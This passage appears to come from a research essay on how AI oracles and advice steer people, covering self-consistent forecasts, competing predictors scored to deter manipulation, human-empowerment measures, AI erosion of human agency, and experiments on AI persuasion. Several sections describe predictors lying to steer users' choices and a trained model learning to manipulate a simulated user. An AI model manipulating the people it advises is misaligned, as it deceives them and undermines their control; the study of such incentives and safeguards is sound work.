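A larger set has all the parts of a smaller one, so enlarging C can only add to the possible results. For operations with this property, a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged, whether or not f is continuous. One builds it up from nothing:

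1. The empty set counts as a part of every set, and stands for no answer. It leads to a chance of 0.4, so 0.4 goes in.
2. If people read 0.4, the chance becomes 0.31, so 0.31 goes in.
3. If they read "0.4 or 0.31", it becomes 0.27. If they act on 0.31 alone, it becomes 0.23. Both go in.
4. One continues in this way, adding any limit that the numbers approach, until nothing new appears.

The resulting set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated values such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process started at 0.4, on the pessimistic side of the tipping point. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that includes 0.4 and every self-consistent number. For the start-up, this set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

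Neither rule leaves the system a choice, but the two rules give the founder very different chances of success. In Heitzig's model, people respond to the middle of the range they read, and a wide range pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. Her chance of success would be 0.4 if the oracle gave no answer. It is 0.41 after the even-handed answer and, by the same formula, only 0.22 after the smallest set. Whoever selects the rule in advance therefore decides whether consulting the oracle barely changes her chances or nearly halves them.

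The oracle's answer depends as much on the starting point as on the rule. For simple questions, Heitzig restricts the answer to a single interval. Suppose that R is continuous, that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that a range never causes a more extreme reaction than the individual forecasts in it would. The interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting. If the baseline were the bank's 20% chance of failing with no system, the oracle would report 5% to 20%. But Heitzig's baseline is a refusal to answer, which gives the bank a 40% chance of failing. This is above the tipping point at 30%, so the oracle reports 40% to 90%.

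Readers can act on an interval by comparing it with their own thresholds. A depositor who would withdraw her savings at a 25% risk can leave them in the bank if the answer is 5% to 20%, and should withdraw them if it is 40% to 90%. Someone with a 10% threshold can't decide from the first interval alone and has to look for other evidence. Heitzig suggests a similar safety check for an AI system's actions. It would allow an action only if the highest probability of harm in the interval was acceptable, and would otherwise block the action or refer it to someone. A very wide interval can also be useful. Investors who read "0.10 to 0.90" learn that the start-up's fate depends largely on what they all come to believe, so they might do well to meet before any of them decides.

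The weak point is f. To compute the set, the oracle has to estimate how people would react to many answers it will never give, and only the answer it publishes leads to an outcome that anyone can check. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate reactions to the others. A system with its own aims could try to shift the set by biasing those estimates, even though it doesn't choose the rule.

### Setting predictors against each other

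In the first step of Hudson's remedy, the person in charge asks what would happen under each available action, rather than what will happen, and then picks an action. Each question specifies the person's reaction, so the prediction can't change the outcome by changing that reaction. But the predictor can still influence which action the person picks.

Suppose the hospital's doctors ask about those patients with and without extra care, and score the predictor by how surprising the result is under its forecast, in bits. If it honestly reports a 20% risk with care and 90% without, the doctors provide the care and the average surprise is 0.72 bits. If it falsely reports a 95% risk with care, they withhold the care and the average surprise is 0.47 bits. The lie gets the better score because deaths at 90% are easier to predict than deaths at 20%. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010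 that with a single predictor, no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the person always takes the action that looks best. (A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to write down in advance how good or bad each one is.)

Hudson uses two or more predictors and gives each one

its own score − the average score of the others

If everybody moves to an action with more predictable results, all the scores rise but the differences between them stay the same. Suppose the lying predictor from the earlier example has a rival that truthfully reports a 20% risk with care. The doctors use the more hopeful report for each action, so they provide the care. The lying predictor's average surprise is then 3.47 bits and its rival's is 0.72, which puts the lying predictor 2.75 bits behind.

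The theorem covers this scoring and a person who considers only the most favourable report for each action and takes the action that looks best. Honesty by everyone is then an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the person takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and the reports about that action are honest. The proof relies on every predictor's expected score being zero in equilibrium. If somebody describes an action so favourably that it looks better than the truth about the best action, the person takes an overpraised action. Another predictor could then earn a positive score by telling the truth about that action, which would not change her choice. If somebody instead undersells the best action, another predictor could earn a positive score by reporting it accurately and getting it chosen. Neither case can therefore be an equilibrium.

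Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these incentives must have this zero-sum form, and infers that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. Under this rule, a predictor gains nothing by lying about actions that nobody takes, but it usually loses nothing either, unless the lie is so large that a rival could gain by exposing it. If the person is willing to choose at random among several acceptable actions, predictors have a reason to be honest about all of them.

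Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a randomly generated neural network to set the true probabilities. He deliberately rewarded predictors during training for influencing a simulated user's choice. Without competition, the model became more accurate about whichever action the user took but less accurate across all eight, and the user's benefit soon levelled off. When predictors competed under the zero-sum score, accuracy and the user's benefit both kept rising. A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between two slightly different versions of it reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for manipulation, while competition with an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward. These results show that the incentive works in training when researchers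 can write down how the user reacts, but nobody can do that for a crowd of depositors.

The theorem also assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor knows more than its rivals about a particular action, it expects to outscore them if that action is chosen, which gives it a reason to get the action chosen. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, so a predictor can still influence what he orders there. The theorem further assumes that the predictors care only about their scores.

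The bank's operators can publish a yes, publish a no or publish nothing. Under Hudson's assumptions, two competing predictors would privately give them the bank's chances of failing in each case, which are 90%, 5% and 40% respectively. Neither predictor would gain from what the operators did next. But the operators would then know which option makes failure least likely, and if they published a no for that reason, they would be steering the depositors themselves.

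## Influence over people and over the options they keep

If the operators publish a "no" to save the bank, they make one outcome much more likely without taking anything away from the depositors, each of whom can still withdraw her savings on Wednesday. A public "yes" may take that option away from most of them. Suppose the bank has 10,000 depositors with equal savings and enough cash to repay 2,000 of them. On Monday, every depositor can either leave her money in the bank or withdraw it. Once the first 2,000 have withdrawn theirs, the other 8,000 no longer have that choice.

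An answer can therefore narrow the future by making one outcome more likely, or by leaving people with fewer outcomes they can still bring about. Optimisation power and KL divergence measure the first kind of narrowing.

### Four open doors

A visitor stands in a corridor with four open doors, each leading to a different room, and she has to go through one of them. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much such a person can affect what happens next. They called it *empowerment*, and defined it as the greatest mutual information that any pattern of acts could produce between what she does and the state that follows:

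empowerment = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing the act A

Here S is the later state, which is the room she ends up in. If she chose each door a quarter of the time, the room would have an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing which door she took would remove all of it. The entropy of four rooms never exceeds 2 bits, so no other pattern of choices can do better, and her empowerment is 2 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states yields log₂ N bits, and acts that change nothing yield zero.

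If somebody locks door 4, the visitor's empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It falls by the same amount if door 4 stays open but now leads to the same room as door 3.

Now suppose all four doors are open and lead to different rooms, but every visitor follows an oracle's written advice to take door 2. The mutual information between what visitors do and where they end up is zero, because neither ever varies. But their empowerment is still 2 bits, because it is the maximum of that mutual information over all possible patterns of acts, including those nobody follows. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, points out that even an agent built to seek empowerment would not choose its acts by the pattern that attains the maximum.

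Advice can also increase empowerment. For example, the woman with the rewired lamp would gain empowerment if somebody told her which way the switch worked that night.

### Whether obeyed advice is a loss

One answer is that the visitors have lost nothing, because the other doors are open and anybody can still use them. If the building is on fire and door 2 leads to the stairs, everyone should take it. A measure that counted following the oracle's advice as a loss would penalise the oracle for giving a correct answer that people believed.

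The other answer is that the visitors have lost something important, because where they go now depends on whoever writes the sign, not on what they want. *Human empowerment in an AI society* takes a similar view and counts any loss of human causal influence over decisions as disempowerment. Unused options may also disappear, since an owner who sees no one go through doors 1, 3 and 4 for a year may brick them up.

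To choose between these answers, we need to know what the visitors would do if they wanted something else. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines *goal revelation* as the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. Like Wentworth's measure of control, it counts what an onlooker could learn about the goal. If visitors are equally likely to want each of the four rooms and go to the one they want, goal revelation is 2 bits. If they all follow the sign whatever they want, it is zero.

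Goal revelation can never exceed empowerment, because a goal can affect events only through what the person does. But it can be high when nobody gets what she wants. Suppose the owner secretly moves every room along by one, so that a visitor who wants room 1 ends up in room 2, and so on. An observer who knows about the change can still work out every visitor's goal, so goal revelation and empowerment are both still 2 bits.

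Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure success directly. They want to give AI systems the objective of protecting human power, which they define by how reliably a person could reach each of the many goals she might have. If V(g) is the chance that she reaches goal g when she pursues it, then

power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. Someone who can choose among *k* goals and be sure of reaching the one she picks has log₂ *k* bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two further outcomes, is worth log₂(4 × ¼), or zero.

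V(g) depends on how the person behaves. The AI system's model of her combines habit with imperfect reasoning, so obeying out of habit lowers her score. A visitor who always takes door 2 reaches only room 2, whichever room she wants, so she has zero bits. If she obeys the sign out of habit half the time and otherwise goes where she likes, she has log₂(1 + 3 × ¼), or 0.81 bits. If she takes door 2 only because she wants what is behind it, and would otherwise ignore the sign, she still has 2 bits.

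The table compares the measures. In the third row, a visitor who wants the locked room picks one of the others at random.

| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open doors, visitors go where they like | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone takes door 2, whatever they want | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Door 4 locked | 1.58 | 1.19 | 1.58 |
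| Rooms secretly moved along by one | 2 | 2 | minus infinity |

This supports a middle answer, that obeyed advice is a loss to the extent that people would go on obeying it when it no longer served their goals. Empowerment does not measure that loss, although it falls as soon as a door is locked. It also counts control that nobody cares about. A room with one exit and a wall that the visitor can turn any of 1,024 colours gives her 10 bits of empowerment, five times the 2 bits she gets from the four doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant told to maximise empowerment can choose such an arrangement over one that lets people reach every goal they might have.

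Heitzig and Potham designed their measure partly for the incentives it would give an AI system. Suppose the system can change, at the last moment, which room each door leads to. Their model person assumes the worst about anything the system hasn't promised not to do, so no door looks better to her than another, and she picks one at random. Even if the system never changes the rooms, she reaches the one she wants only a quarter of the time, which gives her log₂(4 × 1/16), or −2 bits. If the system promises to leave the rooms alone and she reasons well, she has 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the worst-case assumption for the incentive it creates, not because people are really so suspicious.

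The objective also discourages taking power from one person to give it to another. In its simplest version, the system tries to keep the sum of 1/2^power over all people low. Two people with 2 bits each contribute ¼ + ¼, or 0.5. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, they contribute 1/16 + 1, or 1.06, which is worse even though the total is still 4 bits. The objective also counts later power, as does the one in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Advice that did depositors no harm today but left them unable to read a balance sheet in five years would therefore worsen the score.

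Heitzig and Potham conclude cautiously that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. In their simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### How far a platform can move its users

A firm that answers millions of people has a kind of power that one can measure without knowing anybody's goals. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as the furthest the firm could move its users, on average, by changing what its system does:

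performative power = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a fact about user u as things are, such as how long she watches videos of a certain kind, and z_f(u) is what that fact would be if the firm took action f instead. Someone has to choose the facts, the list of actions and the measure of distance, so the definition covers a family of measures.

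The definition averages the size of each person's change, so opposite changes don't cancel out. If a new layout led half the viewers to switch from cookery to football and the other half from football to cookery, the totals would stay the same even though every viewer had switched. The definition also concerns what the firm could do, so a firm may have a great deal of performative power and never use it to steer anyone.

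Hardt and colleagues connect this power to the incentive to make events more predictable. An optimal model is one with the lowest error after people have reacted to it. Its error can be lower than that of a model trained only on past data by at most 4 × L × P, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how sharply the error responds to changes in the data. An oracle trained for accuracy can therefore gain little accuracy by steering readers who hardly react to its answers.

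In a theoretical model of a market, a monopoly has the most performative power, particularly if it can treat each user differently. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none, because users who dislike one firm's demands can switch to the other. *Digital Platforms, Power and Work*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the example of a traffic forecast that millions of drivers read. If a rival service took some of those drivers, each forecast would have less effect on the roads. Competition would reduce that effect less if both services bought the same forecast.

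In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in the field, starting from a European competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, partly by moving rival services down the page. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

The researchers had no access to Google's ranking system, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page on the user's own computer. For each new search, the extension randomly showed the ordinary page, the page with two of the top three results swapped, or the page without the advertisements or shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds and happened before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed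 45,625. They discarded each person's first four days, when participants might have been thinking about the study.

On Google, the first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%. When it was moved down two places, its share fell by 27 percentage points. The result lost even more clicks when it was moved down and the page also had advertisements and shopping boxes at the top. It then got 66% fewer clicks than on a page with neither, although this figure comes only from the 3.2% of events in which Google normally shows a shopping box.

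In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. But Google's usual first result did better in that position than either of its replacements, so users were also judging the results for themselves.

These figures are lower bounds on performative power because they show only the net change in clicks and the researchers tried only mild rearrangements. (The Commission's case included a similar experiment on Bing, which had to stop after a week because users reacted badly to the poorer results.) The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the participants may not be typical, and their Bing data cover only about 600 searches. Still, the Commission's decision reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places.

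The demoted link stayed on the page, one or two lines lower, and anyone could still click on it. Like the sign beside the four doors, the swap changed what many users did without removing any of their options.

### Groups that can settle a decision

A search user can choose a page for herself, but a bank depositor who can decide what to do with her own money has almost no control over whether the bank survives, because that depends on what thousands of others do. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study power over such collective outcomes in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND. According to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the work began when Boudreaux asked how people would know if they were losing their agency by handing decisions to machines.

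The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, and *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

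In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If a third AI system replaces another person, no all-human coalition remains, and one consists entirely of AI systems. Each replacement affects only one seat, so someone who looked at the changes one at a time might see nothing alarming.

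Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can erode human agency. People can lose their places in decisions, AI systems can gain places, and AI systems can control the agenda by shaping the alternatives that reach the people who decide. An oracle has no vote, but it can easily acquire control of the agenda. Suppose a committee of five must choose one of ten proposals and asks an oracle for the best two. The members then vote freely, but the other eight proposals can't win. Counting voting majorities would miss the oracle's influence. It shows up only when the shortlisting is included in the decision, because then no coalition can get a proposal adopted without the oracle.

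The model also has an end state, in which there is only one minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. Every other decisive coalition must then contain it, so nothing can happen unless all the members of the minimal coalition agree. Those members don't have to be machines, since a dictator who decides everything alone would also meet the definition.

The model assumes that one can describe real decisions by listing the coalitions able to settle them, which is easier for a committee than for an economy. Its mathematics establishes what complete erosion would look like, so people can measure how far away it is. It doesn't establish that society is moving towards that state, or how fast. The claim that erosion may become irreversible needs a further premise, that people who stop making decisions eventually lose the skills, institutions and political standing to start again. Moon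 and Boudreaux attribute this idea to several existing theories. To check it, they recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making in practice. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in fields such as government and military operations.

### One answer, many readers

If all five committee members always vote as an oracle advises, the committee still has its ten possible majorities of three people, just as the visitors still have their four doors. Most people don't follow advice every time, but one answer may decide a group's result even if only a few members follow it.

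The case for trusting a group's judgement goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If people judge a yes/no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. This works because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out, which doesn't happen with a mistake in an answer they have all read.

Karge, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, model this for questions with several possible answers. Each person first reaches her own judgement. An AI system then announces its answer to everyone. Each person adopts that answer with probability π and otherwise keeps her own, and the answer with the most votes wins. Let Δ be how much more likely people are, on average, to choose the truth than a particular wrong answer before they hear from the AI system. The group still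 leans towards the truth when the system backs that wrong answer if

(1 − π) × Δ > π

When this holds for every wrong answer, Karge and colleagues can guarantee a minimum chance that the group is right. Their example has 50 people, three possible answers and Δ = 0.3. The AI system is right 80% of the time and chooses each wrong answer 10% of the time. Without the AI system, the guaranteed minimum is 78.9%. If each person has a 5% chance of copying it, the minimum rises to 82.7%, so they describe moderate influence as beneficial in this case.

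But these are very cautious lower bounds. If all 50 people are equally reliable, the group actually finds the truth about 99% of the time with or without the AI system, so the higher guarantee doesn't mean that the group does noticeably better.

Stronger influence can do serious harm. With Δ = 0.3, the condition fails once people copy the system more than 23% of the time. Take 1,000 people who each have a 53% chance of choosing the truth and a 23% chance of choosing either wrong answer. On their own, they would cast about 533 votes for the truth and 233 for each of the others, so the group would almost never be wrong. If each person instead has a 30% chance of copying the AI system, and its answer is wrong, the truth gets about 373 votes and the system's answer about 463.

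The group is now right only when the system is, which is 80% of the time. Yet each person's accuracy has risen from 53% to 61%, because the system is a better judge than she is. Anyone who tested readers one at a time would conclude that the system was helping. Adding more people wouldn't solve the problem, since 30% of the newcomers would copy the system's mistakes too.

Karge and colleagues assume that people form their own views before they see the AI system's answer, that its errors are unrelated to theirs, and that everyone is equally likely to copy it. The first assumption favours the group, because people who read the answer before thinking about the question might have no independent judgement to fall back on.

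Independence protects depositors as it does a jury, even though depositors' choices help determine the fact they are judging. Suppose each of a bank's 10,000 depositors has a 5% chance of wanting all her money back on any given day, for reasons of her own. About 500 will ask for it, and almost never more than 600, so cash for 2,000 is plenty. If they all follow one oracle instead, and withdraw on its answer one day in twenty, each depositor still has a 5% chance of wanting her money on a given day. But they all want it on the same day, and the bank can't pay 8,000 of them.

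## How far short answers move people in experiments

The harm a shared wrong answer can do to a group depends on how often people copy it. Karge and colleagues tried different copying rates in their model without measuring any, and the bank's 90% and 5% are invented. To measure real rates, researchers have to give people a score, a verdict or a sentence of advice and see what they decide. The results vary widely. Judges who saw a risk score changed few of their decisions, while most people facing an artificial moral dilemma agreed with whatever a single sentence recommended.

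### A risk score for judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to require cash bail or allow release on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) describes a two-and-a-half-year trial in which a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants had a risk score at this hearing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, calls it the first field experiment of its kind.

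The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which a formula computes from nine factors covering criminal history and age, but not race or gender. It rates the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime on six levels each, and flags the risk of a new violent crime with a yes or no. These ratings have at most 72 combinations, so they carry at most about 6 bits. A second formula combines them with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and recommends a decision.

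Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They treated the recommendation as a choice between cash bail and a signature bond, and knew what it was even in cases where the judge never saw it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Formula's recommendation | Judge required cash bail without seeing it | Judge required cash bail after seeing it |
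|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges who didn't see the recommendation made the recommended decision 70% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2 points). Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, so the effect barely showed in the overall use of cash bail. In the unit used for the bank, a visible recommendation of cash bail moved the decision by 0.02 bits, compared with 1.65 bits for a public yes.

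These figures also give a rough copying rate. If judges sometimes adopt the recommendation and otherwise decide as they would have without it, the drop in disagreement from 30% to 24.5% implies that they adopted it about 19% of the time, give or take 13 points.

It is harder to find out whether the decisions improved. A judge can make a mistake by requiring bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or by allowing a signature bond to someone who then causes trouble. Nobody can observe the first kind of mistake directly, because it depends on what the person would have done if released without bail. But because the two groups of defendants were randomised, they should contain about the same proportion of people who would commit a new crime on a signature bond. If fewer such people turn up among those given signature bonds in one group, the judge must have required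 bail from correspondingly more of them in that group. The same reasoning works for people who would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

They found no significant difference for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. One likely reason is that the formula's recommendations were worse than the judges' own decisions. Following them automatically would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it, so judges had little to gain by agreeing with the formula more often. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also too harsh when Ben-Michael and colleagues gave it the same facts. Even the best rule they found for deciding when to show judges the recommendation would have reduced errors about new crimes by only one percentage point.

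The trial took place in a single county, and these are interim results that Ben-Michael and colleagues used to illustrate their method. The same judge could see the score in one case and not in the next, so if judges carried habits learned from the score into cases without it, the comparison would understate its influence. The county adopted the score before any of these analyses came out. Clark-Bernhardt announced that from January 2020 the county would provide the score for eligible defendants in custody without randomisation.

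The formula is much simpler than current AI systems, but later research has not contradicted this result. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, concludes that AI aids have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds substantial gaps in what is known about how different judges respond to them, and the average effect could be small even if a few judges follow the advice closely.

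### One sentence of moral advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and its answers were sometimes in favour and sometimes against. They then recruited 1,851 US residents and showed each of them one of these answers with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, somebody can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

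The analysis covered the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. Their judgments followed the advice in both versions, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, but the judgments they said they would have made alone also depended on which advice they had read. They misjudged how the AI had affected them, as did the people who credited a sham AI with improving their performance.

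In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether the arguments in those answers mattered (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). They took one answer for pushing the stranger and one against. Some participants saw the whole answer, and others saw only the sentence with the recommendation. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The table shows the results for the 1,269 people who passed the same two checks.

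| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, one sentence | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, one sentence | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Including the argument did not detectably increase the advice's influence. ChatGPT's advice had a slightly larger effect without it, but the difference could be chance. The last column corresponds to the copying rate in Karge and colleagues' model, so in the model's terms people copied ChatGPT's one-sentence advice about 54% of the time. That is far above the judges' 19%, and above the 23% at which a wrong answer could start to outvote the correct one in the model's example.

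Several features of the experiment probably raise the figure. Excluding people who couldn't remember the advice removes many of those it didn't affect. Few participants probably had a settled opinion on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and their answers affected no one. Every participant also received advice, so each recommendation could be compared only with the opposite one. In other studies, most people asked about the bridge say that pushing is wrong, so the advice to push probably accounts for most of the difference.

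The chatbot's answers are old, and Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. Their age matters less than usual when the answer is a single sentence, because a newer model could produce the same words. Readers may have changed more, because in May 2023 the public had had ChatGPT for only six months.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended the work with two studies totaling 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as an expert's, and it changed some decisions unrelated to morality. It didn't change others, particularly those based on negative emotions. Advice to take a small reward immediately also had no effect.

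### Forecasts and turnout

An election forecast may lead people to think their vote won't matter, even though it doesn't include any advice. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) tested this in *Projecting Confidence* by presenting the same polls in two ways, as a candidate's expected share of the vote and as her chance of winning. The chance of winning is usually much further from 50%. In their first experiment, a candidate with an expected 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning.

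In one experiment, 4,151 participants read about an imaginary Senate race and saw a forecast of a candidate's vote share, chance of winning, or both. Those who saw "55% of the vote" expected the candidate to get 56.5%, while those who saw the equivalent "87% chance of winning" expected 64.6%. Seeing a probability also made people about 7 points more certain of the result on a 100-point scale. Some participants confused the two numbers. Among those who saw only a probability, 8.6% gave nearly the same figure as their estimate of the vote share.

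This change in belief hardly affected what people said they would do. Around 93% said they would vote, whichever numbers they saw, with only tentative evidence that extreme probabilities discouraged a few of them. But people can say they will vote without giving anything up, so the second experiment made voting cost money. Each of 1,171 participants received $15 and played five rounds on one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chances. Participants gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw an expected vote share and a probability of winning, which the researchers picked at random within set limits.

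The further the probability was from 50%, the fewer people paid to vote. A gap of 20 points reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a gap of 40 points reduced it by 6.9. Vote shares had no detectable effect, but the experiment may have missed one. Per percentage point, the estimated effect of vote share was about three-quarters as large as that of probability, and it was much less certain because the displayed vote shares only ranged from 40% to 60%.

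Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only if the vote had more than a one in four chance of deciding the round. Westwood and colleagues found that participants' behaviour fitted a looser judgment of whether their vote might matter, rather than this calculation.

Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts may have mattered in the 2016 US presidential election. Forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Wisconsin by 0.8. However, extreme forecasts in the game in their experiment discouraged the leading and trailing teams about equally. To hurt Clinton, real forecasts would have had to reach more of her supporters than her opponent's, or affect them more. The researchers show that forecasting sites had left-leaning audiences, but they did not measure how this affected the vote.

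The field evidence is mixed. Telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but postcards with the same kind of message had no detectable effect, perhaps because people didn't read them. Turnout in French overseas territories was 12 points lower when they voted after exit polls had come out.

A mistaken forecast may also have moved betting and bond markets. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Betting odds on a Republican win rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose for a short time. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasts still influence markets. But traders could have misread the same partial counts themselves, so the episode is much weaker evidence than a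 randomised trial.

### When the system can write freely

In the first three experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human persuader. The study did not use a short list of answers. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included models from 2025 and 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were instructed to persuade by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

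| Human persuaders | Change they produced, compared with the control chat | Extra change produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

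The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did clearly better than the AI systems' average.

One condition comes close to testing shorter answers. Hackenburg and colleagues cut the AI's messages from an average of 294 words to 55 and made it take about 92 seconds over each, as a debater would. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters but still moved people by nearly 10 points, about 70% of what it achieved without the limits. Because the limits on length and speed were imposed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

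The drop most likely happened because the AI had less room for factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated strongly with how far opinions moved. The correlation was weaker for accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. These correlations are between group averages, so the number of claims may not be the whole cause.

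The arguments in the trolley experiment, by contrast, added nothing. The two results don't really conflict. The longer trolley answer had one recommendation and a few supporting sentences, while a typical unrestricted AI conversation ran to nearly 2,000 words and responded to what the reader wrote. People may also use advice to settle a dilemma quickly but want reasons before they change their minds about a government policy. And a 54-point difference in the proportion of people who approve of an act isn't directly comparable to a 10-point change in average agreement.

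The two numbers in Westwood and colleagues' first experiment came from the same polls, so that experiment also varies the form of an answer. None of these three comparisons tests a bare yes or no against free conversation with the same system. That test would show how much less persuasive an AI system becomes when people confine it to one word.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new decision about donating and could no longer detect either effect. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect on policy opinions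 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Why readers follow an answer

Trust in a source explains less than one might expect about whether people follow its advice. Participants in the one-sentence experiment rated ChatGPT's moral authority at 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.9 for the moral advisor, but followed both about equally. Ikeda found that trust in AI did not predict who followed its advice. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more likely to follow both ChatGPT and experts.

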